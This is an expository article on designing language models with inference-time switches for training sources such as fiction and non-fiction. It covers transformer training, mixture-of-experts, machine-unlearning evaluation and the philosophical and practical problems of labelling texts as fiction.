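# Language models whose training sources, such as fiction and non-fiction, can be switched off at inference

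## The idea of a switch for training sources

A large language model learns from a mixture of text that includes web pages, encyclopaedias, scientific papers, computer code and novels. A switch for training sources would let a user choose, when running the model, which parts of that mixture may affect its answers. Suppose two editors at a publishing house use the same model. One is checking a history of London and asks what the city was like during the plague of 1665. The training text contains diaries and burial records from that year, but also Daniel Defoe's *A Journal of the Plague Year*, a 1722 novel written as an eyewitness account, and this editor wants an answer drawn only from non-fiction. The other is working on a novel set in the same summer and wants the model to draw on Defoe's book and on whatever else it has learned from fiction about pace and dialogue.

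Here, a *source* is any subset of the training text that should go on or off as a unit. Switching a source off means running the model, without retraining it, so that the source no longer affects the outputs.

The first editor could not switch off fiction by typing "use only non-fiction" into the prompt. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes training as setting the network's weights and inference as using those weights to generate text. A prompt changes the context and the computations that follow from it, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model still uses whatever Defoe contributed to them.

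### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the textbook's example, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, most of which are weights that the network multiplies its inputs by. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

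Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, consists of guessing the next token in real text and correcting the weights after each miss. The measure of a miss is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the model given it only 0.08, the loss would have been about 2.53. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the average

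L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(next token | tokens so far).

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. Work on switching sources off often uses both measures, because a model that has actually lost a source should have higher loss and perplexity on text from that source.

The correction works through the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

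new weight = old weight − (step size) × (gradient entry for that weight).

As Jurafsky and Martin put it, "Training adjusts all the weights of the network."

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar blocks through which a vector (a list of numbers) passes for each token. Every block has two main parts. Attention lets the vector for one token take in information from earlier tokens. By the time a model reaches the last word of "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", that word could still refer to the chicken or to the road, and attention mixes information from both into its vector. The feedforward layer then processes each token's vector separately, by the formula

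FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are further parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the original transformer, as Jurafsky and Martin note, this layer expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048 and shrank it back, which takes about two million weights per layer. The block adds the output of each part to the vector and passes the sum upward.

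Nothing in this design records where a text came from. A sentence by Defoe and a sentence from a burial register go through the same attention matrices, W₁ and W₂, and the gradient from either one updates nearly every weight. Gururangan (2024), in the doctoral dissertation *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models*, calls this dense training, meaning that all the data updates all the parameters.

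Subtracting the weight changes that came from fiction would not turn a model trained on both sources into the model that non-fiction alone would have produced. A trained weight equals its starting value plus a small correction from each training step, so a developer could in principle record which corrections came from fiction and subtract them at the end. But each correction depends on the values of all the weights at the time, so the remaining non-fiction corrections would still depend on the fiction the model had already trained on.

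A small experiment in *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) suggests that training does not, by itself, confine one set of texts to its own group of neurons (single units in the network). The researchers trained models on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 further stories repeated 128 times, often enough for the models to memorise them. They then tried to find and disable the neurons responsible for the memorised stories. This did more damage to the models' general ability with language than in a comparison run, where the repeated stories contained strings of random tokens and the same procedure removed the memorised material with less harm. The paper also proves, for a simplified network and under some assumptions, that gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps memorised material separate from general ability. Memorised passages are a narrower target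 than a whole genre, and these models were tiny. But fiction as a whole surely shares more with other English prose than a hundred particular stories do, so there is little reason to expect it to separate more easily.

### Experts and adapters

Some models do have parts that are not always in use. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feedforward layer in a block with several parallel feedforward networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, converts the scores to probabilities and sends the token only to the few experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' outputs, each weighted by its probability. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), such models can use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters on a given input. Developers like them because the model can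 grow very large with little increase in the computation needed to run it. Training usually includes an extra penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, since otherwise it tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained.

The experts in ordinary mixtures of experts do not each handle one subject, such as fiction or medicine, so they don't provide a ready-made switch for training sources. Lasy and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and listed for each expert the 20 features of the text that best predicted its selection. An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters of meaning on average, compared with one if it covered a single coherent domain and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. They also found that text from the different collections in the Pile, a large corpus of books, papers, web pages and other material,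 reached the experts in roughly the proportions of the corpus as a whole. They suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert with little downside because they seldom appear together, and that the penalty for using experts unevenly may spread text from one domain across many of them.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the quarter of a standard mixture-of-experts model's experts most relevant to a subject, and the model's score on exam questions in that subject fell by about 10 percentage points. When they kept only an eighth, it fell by 15. The model's experts had specialised in things like prepositions and punctuation, which every source contains. A switch has to do the reverse, disabling a few experts to remove one subject while leaving other subjects intact, but the obstacle is the same because each subject depends on experts throughout the model.

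Findings on how far experts specialise are mixed. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) summarises earlier analyses in which routing only weakly followed the subject divisions people would draw, but it also mentions early multilingual models with experts that favoured particular languages. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that, for every domain and layer examined, some experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons tied only to that domain. Disabling one of these experts would still affect other domains, because it also processes their text, and would leave the target domain's neurons in other experts active.

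An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model while the original weights stay fixed. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the extra weights form two thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large matrices. For a matrix of 512 by 2,048, an adapter of rank 8 has 20,480 weights, about 2 per cent of the million or so in the original. Removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly, so an adapter trained on novels works as a switch for whatever it learned from them. Removing it does not remove what the base model had already learned from novels in its own training text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that many adapters can share one base model efficiently but may lack the capacity to absorb what a model would learn from a source in pretraining.

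### Reasons for wanting a switch

Separating training sources takes deliberate work, and most people who have tried it were not aiming to separate out fiction. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a separately trained expert for each of several datasets, and lists the constraints on data use that led to this design.

For most published text, the first concerns are copyright and consent. If a licence permits research but forbids commercial use, a university could run the model with the source on and a company could run the same model with it off. Rights can also expire after training. In the United States, fair use may allow transformative uses of copyrighted work, but Jurafsky and Martin consider it unclear whether that still holds when a model's output competes in the market with the text it learned from. A model that writes novels after training on novels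 comes close to that case. They also report a sharp rise in websites that prohibit crawling, with no clear answer on whether the prohibitions apply to text already collected. A switch would not undo the copying done for training, so it helps more with restrictions on how people use a model than with objections to training it at all.

People in the same organisation may also have different access rights. Shi and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot, which has to tailor its suggestions to the internal code each engineer is allowed to see. Hospitals and banks hold records under similar rules, and often cannot share them with an outside developer.

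Some material is harmful in one setting and useful in another. Shi and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which a researcher may want active in order to classify abuse but which a product for the general public should not draw on. Jurafsky and Martin cite evidence that data filtering, which leaves such text out of training altogether, makes models somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. Roland and colleagues make the same case for more dangerous knowledge. A scientist making a vaccine needs some of the same knowledge as someone making a biological weapon, and a developer with a single model must either give both of them the capability or deny it to both.

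Roland and colleagues regard separately trained models, each without the restricted data, as the gold standard, but training them is expensive. A developer needs two models to control one source. Shi and colleagues worked with seven restricted sets, including one of creative writing. Switching seven sets on or off independently allows 128 combinations, each of which would need its own training run. Gururangan describes the broader goal of letting users, rather than a model's designers, decide what data it covers.

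The editor checking the history of London has a simpler motive, to keep invention apart from fact. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has a similar one in the essay *Dream, Truth, & Good*, which says that current training "messily merges" three layers. Pretraining on internet text produces a "dream machine", good at continuing any document in the manner of its author. Later training is meant to make the outputs true, and much of it is also meant to make them helpful and harmless. Demski argues that the layers interfere with one another because nobody takes care to preserve the first ability while adding the others. When a user asks Anthropic's model Claude for fiction, the story tends to come out partly in the assistant's own voice. Demski would instead give the model explicit controls for authorship. The essay's evidence is anecdotal, but one anecdote comes from someone who had built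 writing tools and found that models without the later training were essential for useful help with prose.

A fiction switch would address only part of this complaint. Demski's layers are stages of training with different goals, whereas fiction and non-fiction are both texts within the first stage. The assistant's voice that would annoy the second editor comes from the later stages, so the switch would not remove it. Switching fiction off would not make a model truthful either. Demski's plan for a truth layer would have the model write as the most knowledgeable author possible. One reader objected with the question "How many fingers am I holding behind my back?" An author who knew everything would answer it, so a model imitating that author would give a number, probably a wrong one. The objection also applies to a model trained only on non-fiction, which would still be predicting what a text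 of that kind is likely to contain. For the first editor, a working switch would keep Defoe's inventions out of the answer, but the model could still make up details of its own.

Whether anyone can build such a switch depends on three questions. The first is whether a model can learn from fiction and non-fiction together and still keep what it learned from each separate, when both are written in the same language and describe much of the same world. If it can, the second is which methods make this possible and how much they reduce the model's performance when every source is on. The third is how completely the switch removes what the model learned from a source, compared with a model trained in the same way without that source.

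## What it means for a source to be off

When the editor checking the history of London switches fiction off, the model should behave as though it had never been trained on any. The direct way to test this is to train a second model in the same way on everything except the fiction, and compare the two. This second model, called the *retrained reference*, serves only as the standard for that comparison, so users don't need access to it.

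### The retrained reference

The idea of a source being off comes from machine unlearning, a field that looks for ways to delete particular data from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019), deletion succeeds when training on a text and then deleting it gives the same distribution of models as never training on that text. A distribution here means all the models that a procedure could produce and how likely each one is. The definition compares distributions because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. Two runs on identical text end with different weights, so a difference between two models does not prove that they were trained on different text.

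Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call this exact unlearning, and set beside it an approximate version that allows some distance between the distributions. Write D for the whole training text and F for the fiction in it. For a switch, the two conditions become

exact: distribution of (model with F off) = distribution of (model trained on D without F)

approximate: distance between these two distributions ≤ τ,

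where τ is a tolerance that somebody has to choose. One popular measure of distance, borrowed from the mathematics of data privacy, requires that for every set of outcomes S

Pr[switched-off model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference in S] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier for one model than for the other. The outcomes may be weights or behaviour. Behaviour suits a switch better, since a model with a separate module for fiction and an ordinary model do not have the same list of weights to compare.

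Checking only that the model fails on fiction can miss abilities that it learned from fiction and still uses elsewhere. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. After an attempt at deletion, the model might no longer reproduce any of the solutions but keep the general improvement. Comparing it with a model that never saw the solutions would reveal this, because that model would do worse on new problems. Similarly, a model that cannot quote a line of Defoe may still write dialogue using what it learned from his novels.

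The reference also keeps an evaluator from expecting too much. A model that never read fiction would still predict much of it, because novels share their grammar and most of their vocabulary with biographies and newspapers. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training set of shapes with many circles and only a few stars. If someone deletes two circles and a star and retrains, the new model still gets the deleted circles right, because it learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. Most sentences in a novel are like the circles, in that a sentence such as "She closed the door and went downstairs" could also come from a memoir. The model would probably miss an invented place name, as it missed the star.

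The same paper gives a formula for what a training example contributes to the model's performance on that example:

contribution = Pr(correct, with the example in training) − Pr(correct, with the example left out).

Suppose a model that read a novel predicts a certain word correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a model that did not read it does so 60 per cent of the time. Switching the novel off should lower the first model's accuracy to 60 per cent. Roland and colleagues saw this kind of pattern in real text. When they disabled what a model had learned from virology papers, its loss in a sentence about a herpes virus rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly at all on function words.

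Even after a source is completely removed, a model's outputs can look as if it were still on. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Its training data still included personal photographs in which the character appeared, and it can produce pictures that resemble him. Likewise, a language model trained without novels could describe *A Journal of the Plague Year* from encyclopaedias and works of criticism, even if the switch worked correctly.

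Training a reference for one of the largest models costs about as much as training the model itself, so Yoon and colleagues accept a clearly stated substitute, such as a smaller-scale study or a copy of the model saved before the source entered training. Deciding what the reference should leave out is harder. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spiderman from a model should also mean removing photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish deleting a given set of examples from deleting the whole concept behind them, and note that the two coincide only when the set contains every example of the concept. If a developer labels nine-tenths of the novels in the training text as fiction and misses the rest, a reference trained without the labelled novels is still trained on the others. Even if the switch matched that reference perfectly, the editor would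 still get answers drawn partly from fiction.

### Removal, suppression and refusal

Suppose a user switches fiction off, asks about a minor character in an obscure novel and gets no useful answer. One explanation is *removal*: the running model contains nothing it learned from the novel, and the user cannot easily bring it back. Another is *suppression*, in which the weights still contain what the model learned but something keeps it out of ordinary outputs. Yoon and colleagues list several methods of suppression. A developer can lower the probability of particular answers, scramble the model's internal activations when the topic comes up, teach it a replacement answer or put a filter around the model. In refusal, the most visible of these methods, the developer trains the model to say that it doesn't know or cannot help, which changes when it answers but leaves what it learned in place.

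Training a model to refuse questions about novels would do little for the editor checking the history of London, because the model would have no cue to decline an ordinary question about the plague. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, as Bogen and colleagues point out, so the system as a whole still contains what the developer wanted to remove.

Suppression can be enough when the only concern is what users see, as Yoon and colleagues accept. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes suppression as the pragmatic choice because true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is difficult at scale and may make the model less useful.

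A module for fiction complicates the distinction, because its weights still exist after the user turns it off. The distinction applies to the running model. If a company hosts the model and users cannot load the module, turning it off removes its contents. If the company publishes all the weights, anyone can turn the module back on, so the company would have to delete it before release. In both cases, the model keeps any *leakage*, meaning what it learned from fiction and stored in parameters that stay active.

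### Exact removal by construction

The sure way to rule out leakage is to train the model so that the source never affects the parameters that stay in use when that source is off. An early method with this guarantee is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues designed for classifiers.

The developer divides the training data into shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The models share no gradients or weights. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each one. To answer a query, the developer combines the predictions of all the models by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. When someone withdraws an example, the developer finds the one model that used it, loads the copy saved before the slice containing it, and retrains from there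 without the example.

With S shards of R slices each, this can speed up retraining for a single request by a factor of up to S(R + 1)/2, or 510 for 20 shards of 50 slices. The speedup was far smaller for several requests, since each can fall in a different shard. Retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting from scratch for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

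SISA retrains part of the system after each deletion request, but it could also work as a switch if the developer sorted the data by source and gave fiction its own shards. The developer could then switch fiction off without retraining by leaving the models trained on those shards out of the vote. The remaining system would be exactly what the same procedure produces without the fiction, as long as the rule that combines the models' predictions does not depend on the fiction either. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to weight the models' votes, but noted that they would have to retrain it whenever someone withdrew part of its training data. A router trained on fiction raises the same problem in a modular language model.

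The guarantee can come with a loss of accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of the data and may learn poorly as a result. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining for 39 requests, and the share of photographs for which the right label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. On such difficult tasks, the researchers could reduce the loss of accuracy to about two points by starting from a model already trained on other data. But switching off shards doesn't remove that shared starting model.

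The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) judges SISA's overhead prohibitive for large language models because of its partitions and saved copies. A switch between two known sources would need only two partitions and no saved copies, so this objection applies to it less strongly. It would still require training two models that each learn English separately. A developer also couldn't add the guarantee to an existing model, because exact methods typically need a particular training procedure, as *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes.

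### Testing approximate removal

When sources share parameters, a developer usually has no such guarantee and has to test how close the switched-off model comes to the reference. The most direct test is to compare the two models' loss on held-out text from the source, in this case novels that neither model was trained on.

Raw losses are hard to interpret. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so a gap of 0.1 may stand for a little training or a great deal. Roland and colleagues convert losses into amounts of training with a measure called the *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the sources, record its loss on each source about 100 times along the way, and fit the curve

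L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each source. Turning the formula round gives the number of steps that the baseline needed to reach a loss ℓ:

L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

The compute ratio of a model M on a source D is then

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on D).

A ratio of 1 means that M predicts the source as well as the fully trained baseline does, and a ratio of 0.5 means it predicts the source as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

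In an invented example, the loss curve for fiction has A = 8, s₀ = 1,000 and α = 0.1, and the baseline trains for 99,000 steps, so its final loss is 8 × 100,000^(−0.1), or 2.53. A model with fiction switched off has a loss of 2.70. The baseline reached 2.70 after (8/2.70)^10 − 1,000 steps, about 51,150, so the compute ratio is 51,150/99,000, or 0.52. The model's loss is less than 7 per cent higher than the baseline's, but the baseline took nearly half of its training steps to get from 2.70 to 2.53. If the retrained reference has a loss of 2.72, its ratio is 0.48. Switching fiction off has therefore come close to matching the retrained reference, and the remaining difference of 0.04 could be leakage or chance variation between training runs.

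Roland and colleagues describe a ratio of 0 as ideal for a source that is off. On the invented curve, a ratio of 0 means a loss of 4.01, the value at step zero, and a model that had learned English from non-fiction would almost certainly do better. In their experiment with children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them. The sensible target is therefore the reference's score, and a ratio well below it suggests damage or suppression. Another weakness of loss is that it averages over every token, so a few remembered names and plot twists barely change it.

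Questions about facts found only in the source are more sensitive to such details. But facts from real novels usually also appear in reviews and encyclopaedias. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a dataset of invented facts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sketched 100 made-up events, expanded each into an outline of people and places, and turned the outlines into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions, such as where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place (Lake Ypsilon). GPT-4o then tried to answer every question without seeing the document, and the accuracy tests used only the questions it could not answer this way.

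These documents describe fictional events, but they imitate ordinary web text and avoid fantasy and science fiction, so they can't be used to test whether a model has lost the style of a novel. They do let a developer control where each fact appears. The developer could put some events in the fiction source and others in the non-fiction source, and leave the rest out of training. With fiction off, the model should do no better on events from the fiction source than on events left out of training, and it should still answer questions about events from the non-fiction source.

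A good score on planted facts does not by itself prove that the facts leaked, so a test also needs events that were left out of training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues continued the training of Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of 5 per cent invented documents and 95 per cent web text. The invented documents covered two-thirds of the events. On multiple-choice questions about those events, accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent. On questions about the remaining third, which the model had never read about, it rose from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent. The second gain was only about half a point smaller than the first, even though the model had no facts to remember. It had apparently learned what sort of answer to expect in documents like these. Flaws in the questions may have contributed, since many wrong options were easy to eliminate and "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions.

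A bad score can also mislead, because the model may still have the knowledge. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, and found that unlearning made them answer many questions wrongly. When the researchers rearranged the answer options, the models got 25 per cent of these questions right in every new order, compared with 6 per cent for the retrained reference, so the unlearned models evidently kept some of the knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), also about such models, adds that unlearning erases invented facts much faster than real ones if the developer added the invented facts by fine-tuning after pretraining. A fair test of a source switch should therefore mix in the invented facts from the start of pretraining.

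Verbatim extraction tests give the model the beginning of a text from the source and check whether it continues word for word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked for the last 50 tokens of each document, and found almost no exact matches for documents outside the training set at any stage. A long exact match is therefore good evidence that a text is still in the model, but the absence of one shows little, because a model can learn a text's facts or style without being able to recite it. A model can also memorize a text without gaining much usable knowledge from it. Models trained on bare outlines of the events fitted them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. For a genre such as fiction, where much of the influence is likely to be stylistic, extraction tests cover only a small part of what a switch has to remove.

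A *relearning test* looks for influence that ordinary outputs do not reveal. The evaluator briefly fine-tunes the switched-off model on the removed source and measures how fast the ability returns. If the model was only suppressing the ability, a little training should restore it. Roland and colleagues used a fixed sample of 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) for each source in their larger experiments, and recorded the lowest loss each model reached.

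Since any model learns something from new text, the reference model has to go through the same fine-tuning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) found that a retrained model recovered some ability even when the fine-tuning data contained none of the deleted facts, though it tested much simpler models, which represent networks of linked facts. Gains are also hard to compare between models that start at different accuracies, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes, so it compares models that had nearly equal scores before the test.

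The choice of fine-tuning text can also change the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a case in which text with the same sentence format but different subjects restored forgotten answers, while text about the same subjects in another format did not. Fiction differs from non-fiction partly in form, so an evaluator would need to try several kinds of text before concluding that a source stays off. The amount of text matters too, because even a model never trained on novels would learn to write them from enough examples. Passing the test therefore shows only that a small amount of fine-tuning does not restore the ability.

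### One-way and two-way switches

The editor's switch is a *one-way switch*, which turns fiction off and leaves non-fiction on. GRAM, the modular design that Roland and colleagues propose, works this way. Its *core* is active on every input, and each additional source has a module that can be disabled. If non-fiction trains the core, the core can supply the grammar and general knowledge that the fiction module builds on. But nobody can then switch non-fiction off, because the core includes the attention layers and everything else the fiction module needs.

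A *two-way switch* can turn off either source. It has two retrained references, one trained without fiction and one without non-fiction, and the model must match the one trained without the source that is off. With non-fiction off, nothing the model learned from non-fiction may stay active, so the core cannot be trained on non-fiction.

The developer could leave out the core. SISA has none, and neither does DEMix, an earlier language model design with a separate expert for each domain. Roland and colleagues object that each DEMix module has to learn basic language structure separately, which works badly for domains with little text. This objection is weaker for fiction and non-fiction because both are plentiful, though each module would still have to learn English separately.

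Another option is to train the core on text that nobody will want to switch off. Very little writing could teach general English while being neither fiction nor non-fiction, so a developer would more likely exempt some of each from the switch, perhaps out-of-copyright novels and government reports. "Off" would then mean off except for the exempt text, and both references would have to include that text.

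The developer could also train the core on both sources and try to limit it to what can be learned from either one alone. Removal could then at best be approximate, because fiction would have helped to set the core's weights. For example, if the core learned from novels only that English adjectives usually come before their nouns, the reference would have learned the same from newspapers, and the two models would behave alike. How well this works depends on how much fiction and non-fiction have in common, and on whether training can keep everything else out of the core.

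## Where fiction ends and what the two sources share

Before training a model with a fiction switch, a developer has to decide which documents count as fiction. *A Journal of the Plague Year* is a novel, but it describes a real epidemic, and many other texts also combine invention with fact. The developer could sort texts by where they came from, whether their sentences are true, what their authors intended or what genre they belong to, but many texts would count as fiction by one of these criteria and not by another.

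### What makes a text fiction

Origin is the easiest criterion to apply. If a publisher licenses its novels to the developer, every file it delivers belongs to the fiction source, and nobody has to read any of them. Origin is enough when the switch exists to honour a licence, since the licence covers the same files whatever they contain. But most training text doesn't arrive in such a clearly defined collection. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web* that early training sets combined named collections such as Wikipedia and BookCorpus, whereas most text now comes from web crawls, often with no summary of their contents.

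Named collections also contain a mix of writing. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored 3.7 million documents from Dolma, an open training corpus, for 12 features of narrative, including conflict, sensory detail and how closely a text follows one character's point of view. On average, documents from the same collection varied 96 per cent as much as documents from the whole corpus. The scores do not measure fiction, because a narrative can be true, but they show that a collection's name is a poor guide to the writing in it.

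Sorting by truth, as the editor checking the history of London might prefer, would put every false sentence with the novels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the usual objections. A physics textbook with mistakes would count as fiction, and a historical novel would count as non-fiction if the parts its author made up happened to match real events. Sorting sentence by sentence creates other problems. In *Fiction as a Genre*, the philosopher Friend cites the opening of Elizabeth Gaskell's novel *Mary Barton*, which describes some fields near Manchester and the public footpath across them. The fields were real, and Gaskell meant readers to believe the description. Sorting by truth would put this sentence in the non-fiction source and the characters' conversations in the fiction source. Somebody would also have to check the facts in trillions of tokens.

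Many philosophers look to the author's intentions instead. Gregory Currie counts a work as fiction if its author intends readers to make-believe the content because they recognise that intention, and if the work is true at most by accident. In 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World", a news article that Janet Cooke had largely made up. Cooke wanted readers to believe it, so it fails Currie's first condition and is non-fiction by his test. Harry Deutsch, who defines fiction by the author's invention, counts it as fiction.

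Friend finds exceptions to the test of intention too. Gore Vidal wrote seven novels to introduce readers to American history as he interpreted it, and much of their content is therefore true, not by accident. The Roman historian Tacitus made up speeches and battle scenes that readers knew not to believe, yet the *Annals* is a work of history. Defenders of the test reply that it applies to parts of a work, so a novel mixes fiction and assertion. Friend objects that this doesn't explain how people classify the whole book. The objection matters less for switching a source off than for a theory of literature, because a developer can assign different passages of one book to different sources.

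Friend proposes treating fiction and non-fiction as genres. Invented content tends to place a work in fiction and counts against calling it non-fiction, but the category the author chose and the conventions of the time also count. Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* is therefore still journalism, despite its novelistic technique and some falsified details. A work's genre can also change after publication. James Frey published *A Million Little Pieces* as a true account of drug abuse, and the publisher reclassified it when the fabrications came to light.

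The table applies the criteria to five kinds of text. Origin and genre share a column because they usually agree in these cases.

| Text | By origin or genre | By the author's intention | By truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical novel | Fiction | Mixed: readers should imagine the plot but believe much of the setting | Mixed |
| Memoir with invented dialogue | Non-fiction | Non-fiction, if the author wants readers to believe the dialogue | Mixed |
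| Book review that retells the plot | Non-fiction | Non-fiction | Non-fiction, if "Holmes solved the case" is short for "in the story, Holmes solved the case" |
| News hoax | Non-fiction | Non-fiction | Fiction |
| Thought experiment in a philosophy paper | Non-fiction | Mixed: readers should imagine the case but assess the argument | Mixed |

Berkeley's *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous*, a philosophical argument written as a conversation, is close to the case in the last row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kendall Walton complained that under the ordinary concept of fiction, such works are liable to count as both fiction and non-fiction.

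Genre is the most practical criterion for a fiction switch, because publishers and libraries have already sorted many books by it. It also suits the editor working on a novel, who wants everything a model can learn from novels, whether true or invented. It serves the other editor less well, because turning fiction off would keep Cooke's inventions, which appeared in a newspaper, and remove the accurate history in Vidal's novels.

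### How texts get their labels

Even for books, the catalogue may not record the genre. The British Library has digitised 49,455 titles, mostly from the nineteenth century, but their catalogue data is incomplete. According to *Overview of the Project*, by the research project Living with Machines, library staff looked at title pages and recorded, among other things, whether each book was fiction. They defined fiction as creative writing in general, including poetry and drama. The project then trained a classifier to predict this label from the title alone.

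Living with Machines' *Training our first book genre classification model* reports a test of a classifier on 850 new titles, of which 296 were fiction. The classifier labelled 91 per cent correctly. Its precision and recall figures imply that it missed about 18 works of fiction and wrongly labelled about 55 other books as fiction, among them *The Geological Observer*. Another version, which Living with Machines released publicly, scored 93 per cent on a test set with the same number of titles in each class, but it missed about 36 works of fiction and mislabelled about 27 other books. Choosing the version with the better overall score would therefore leave twice as many works of fiction in the non-fiction source.

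These figures also exclude the hardest cases. Of the project's 4,398 original labels, 18 were for books marked as containing both fiction and non-fiction, and 6 were for books the annotator couldn't classify. The project dropped these before training and tested only on titles with a definite label. A classifier given the whole book would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to decide how to treat mixed books.

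Most web pages have no library catalogue entry, so Wettig and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B sort 100,000 of them into 24 formats and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate its choices. "Creative Writing" covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, while memoirs fall under "Nonfiction Writing". A page that combines several formats is labelled only with the most prominent one. The researchers tested the classifier on pages where Llama was at least 75 per cent confident, about four-fifths of the total. It agreed with Llama on 91.8 per cent of these pages overall and 80.5 per cent in the worst category. Llama is an imperfect standard, since it repeated only 97 per cent of its format labels on these pages when the researchers reordered the categories and examples.

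Small error rates matter a great deal when fiction is rare. Wettig and colleagues labelled a web corpus of 200 billion tokens, of which 1.9 per cent, or about 3.8 billion, were creative writing. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a classifier finds 90 per cent of this writing and wrongly adds 1 per cent of everything else. The fiction source would then contain 3.4 billion tokens of creative writing and almost 2 billion tokens of other text, so more than a third of it would be mislabelled. The other 380 million tokens of creative writing would make up about 0.2 per cent of the non-fiction source. Even this small share can matter. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments with GRAM, each restricted subject made up about 0.25 per cent of the training text, and the models learned enough from each that removing it had a clear effect.

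Grouping similar documents automatically would not avoid the need for labels. When Wettig and colleagues divided the corpus into 24 clusters, the clusters matched the pages' topics more closely than their formats, scoring about 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A love story would tend to share a cluster with relationship advice. Even a correct format label covers a wide range of writing. Johnson and colleagues found that pages in the creative-writing format varied as much in their narrative features as the whole corpus did.

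Labelling schemes also differ on where fiction ends. The instructions in *propella-1* (2026) put film reviews in the same "creative" category as short stories, and allow a document to have several labels. A developer using such labels needs a further rule for documents that are both creative and analytical. The first editor would want them off whenever fiction is off, which would also remove some criticism. The cost of labelling is less of an obstacle than these choices. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a 24-trillion-token corpus in which a small model labelled every document, including by type of web page.

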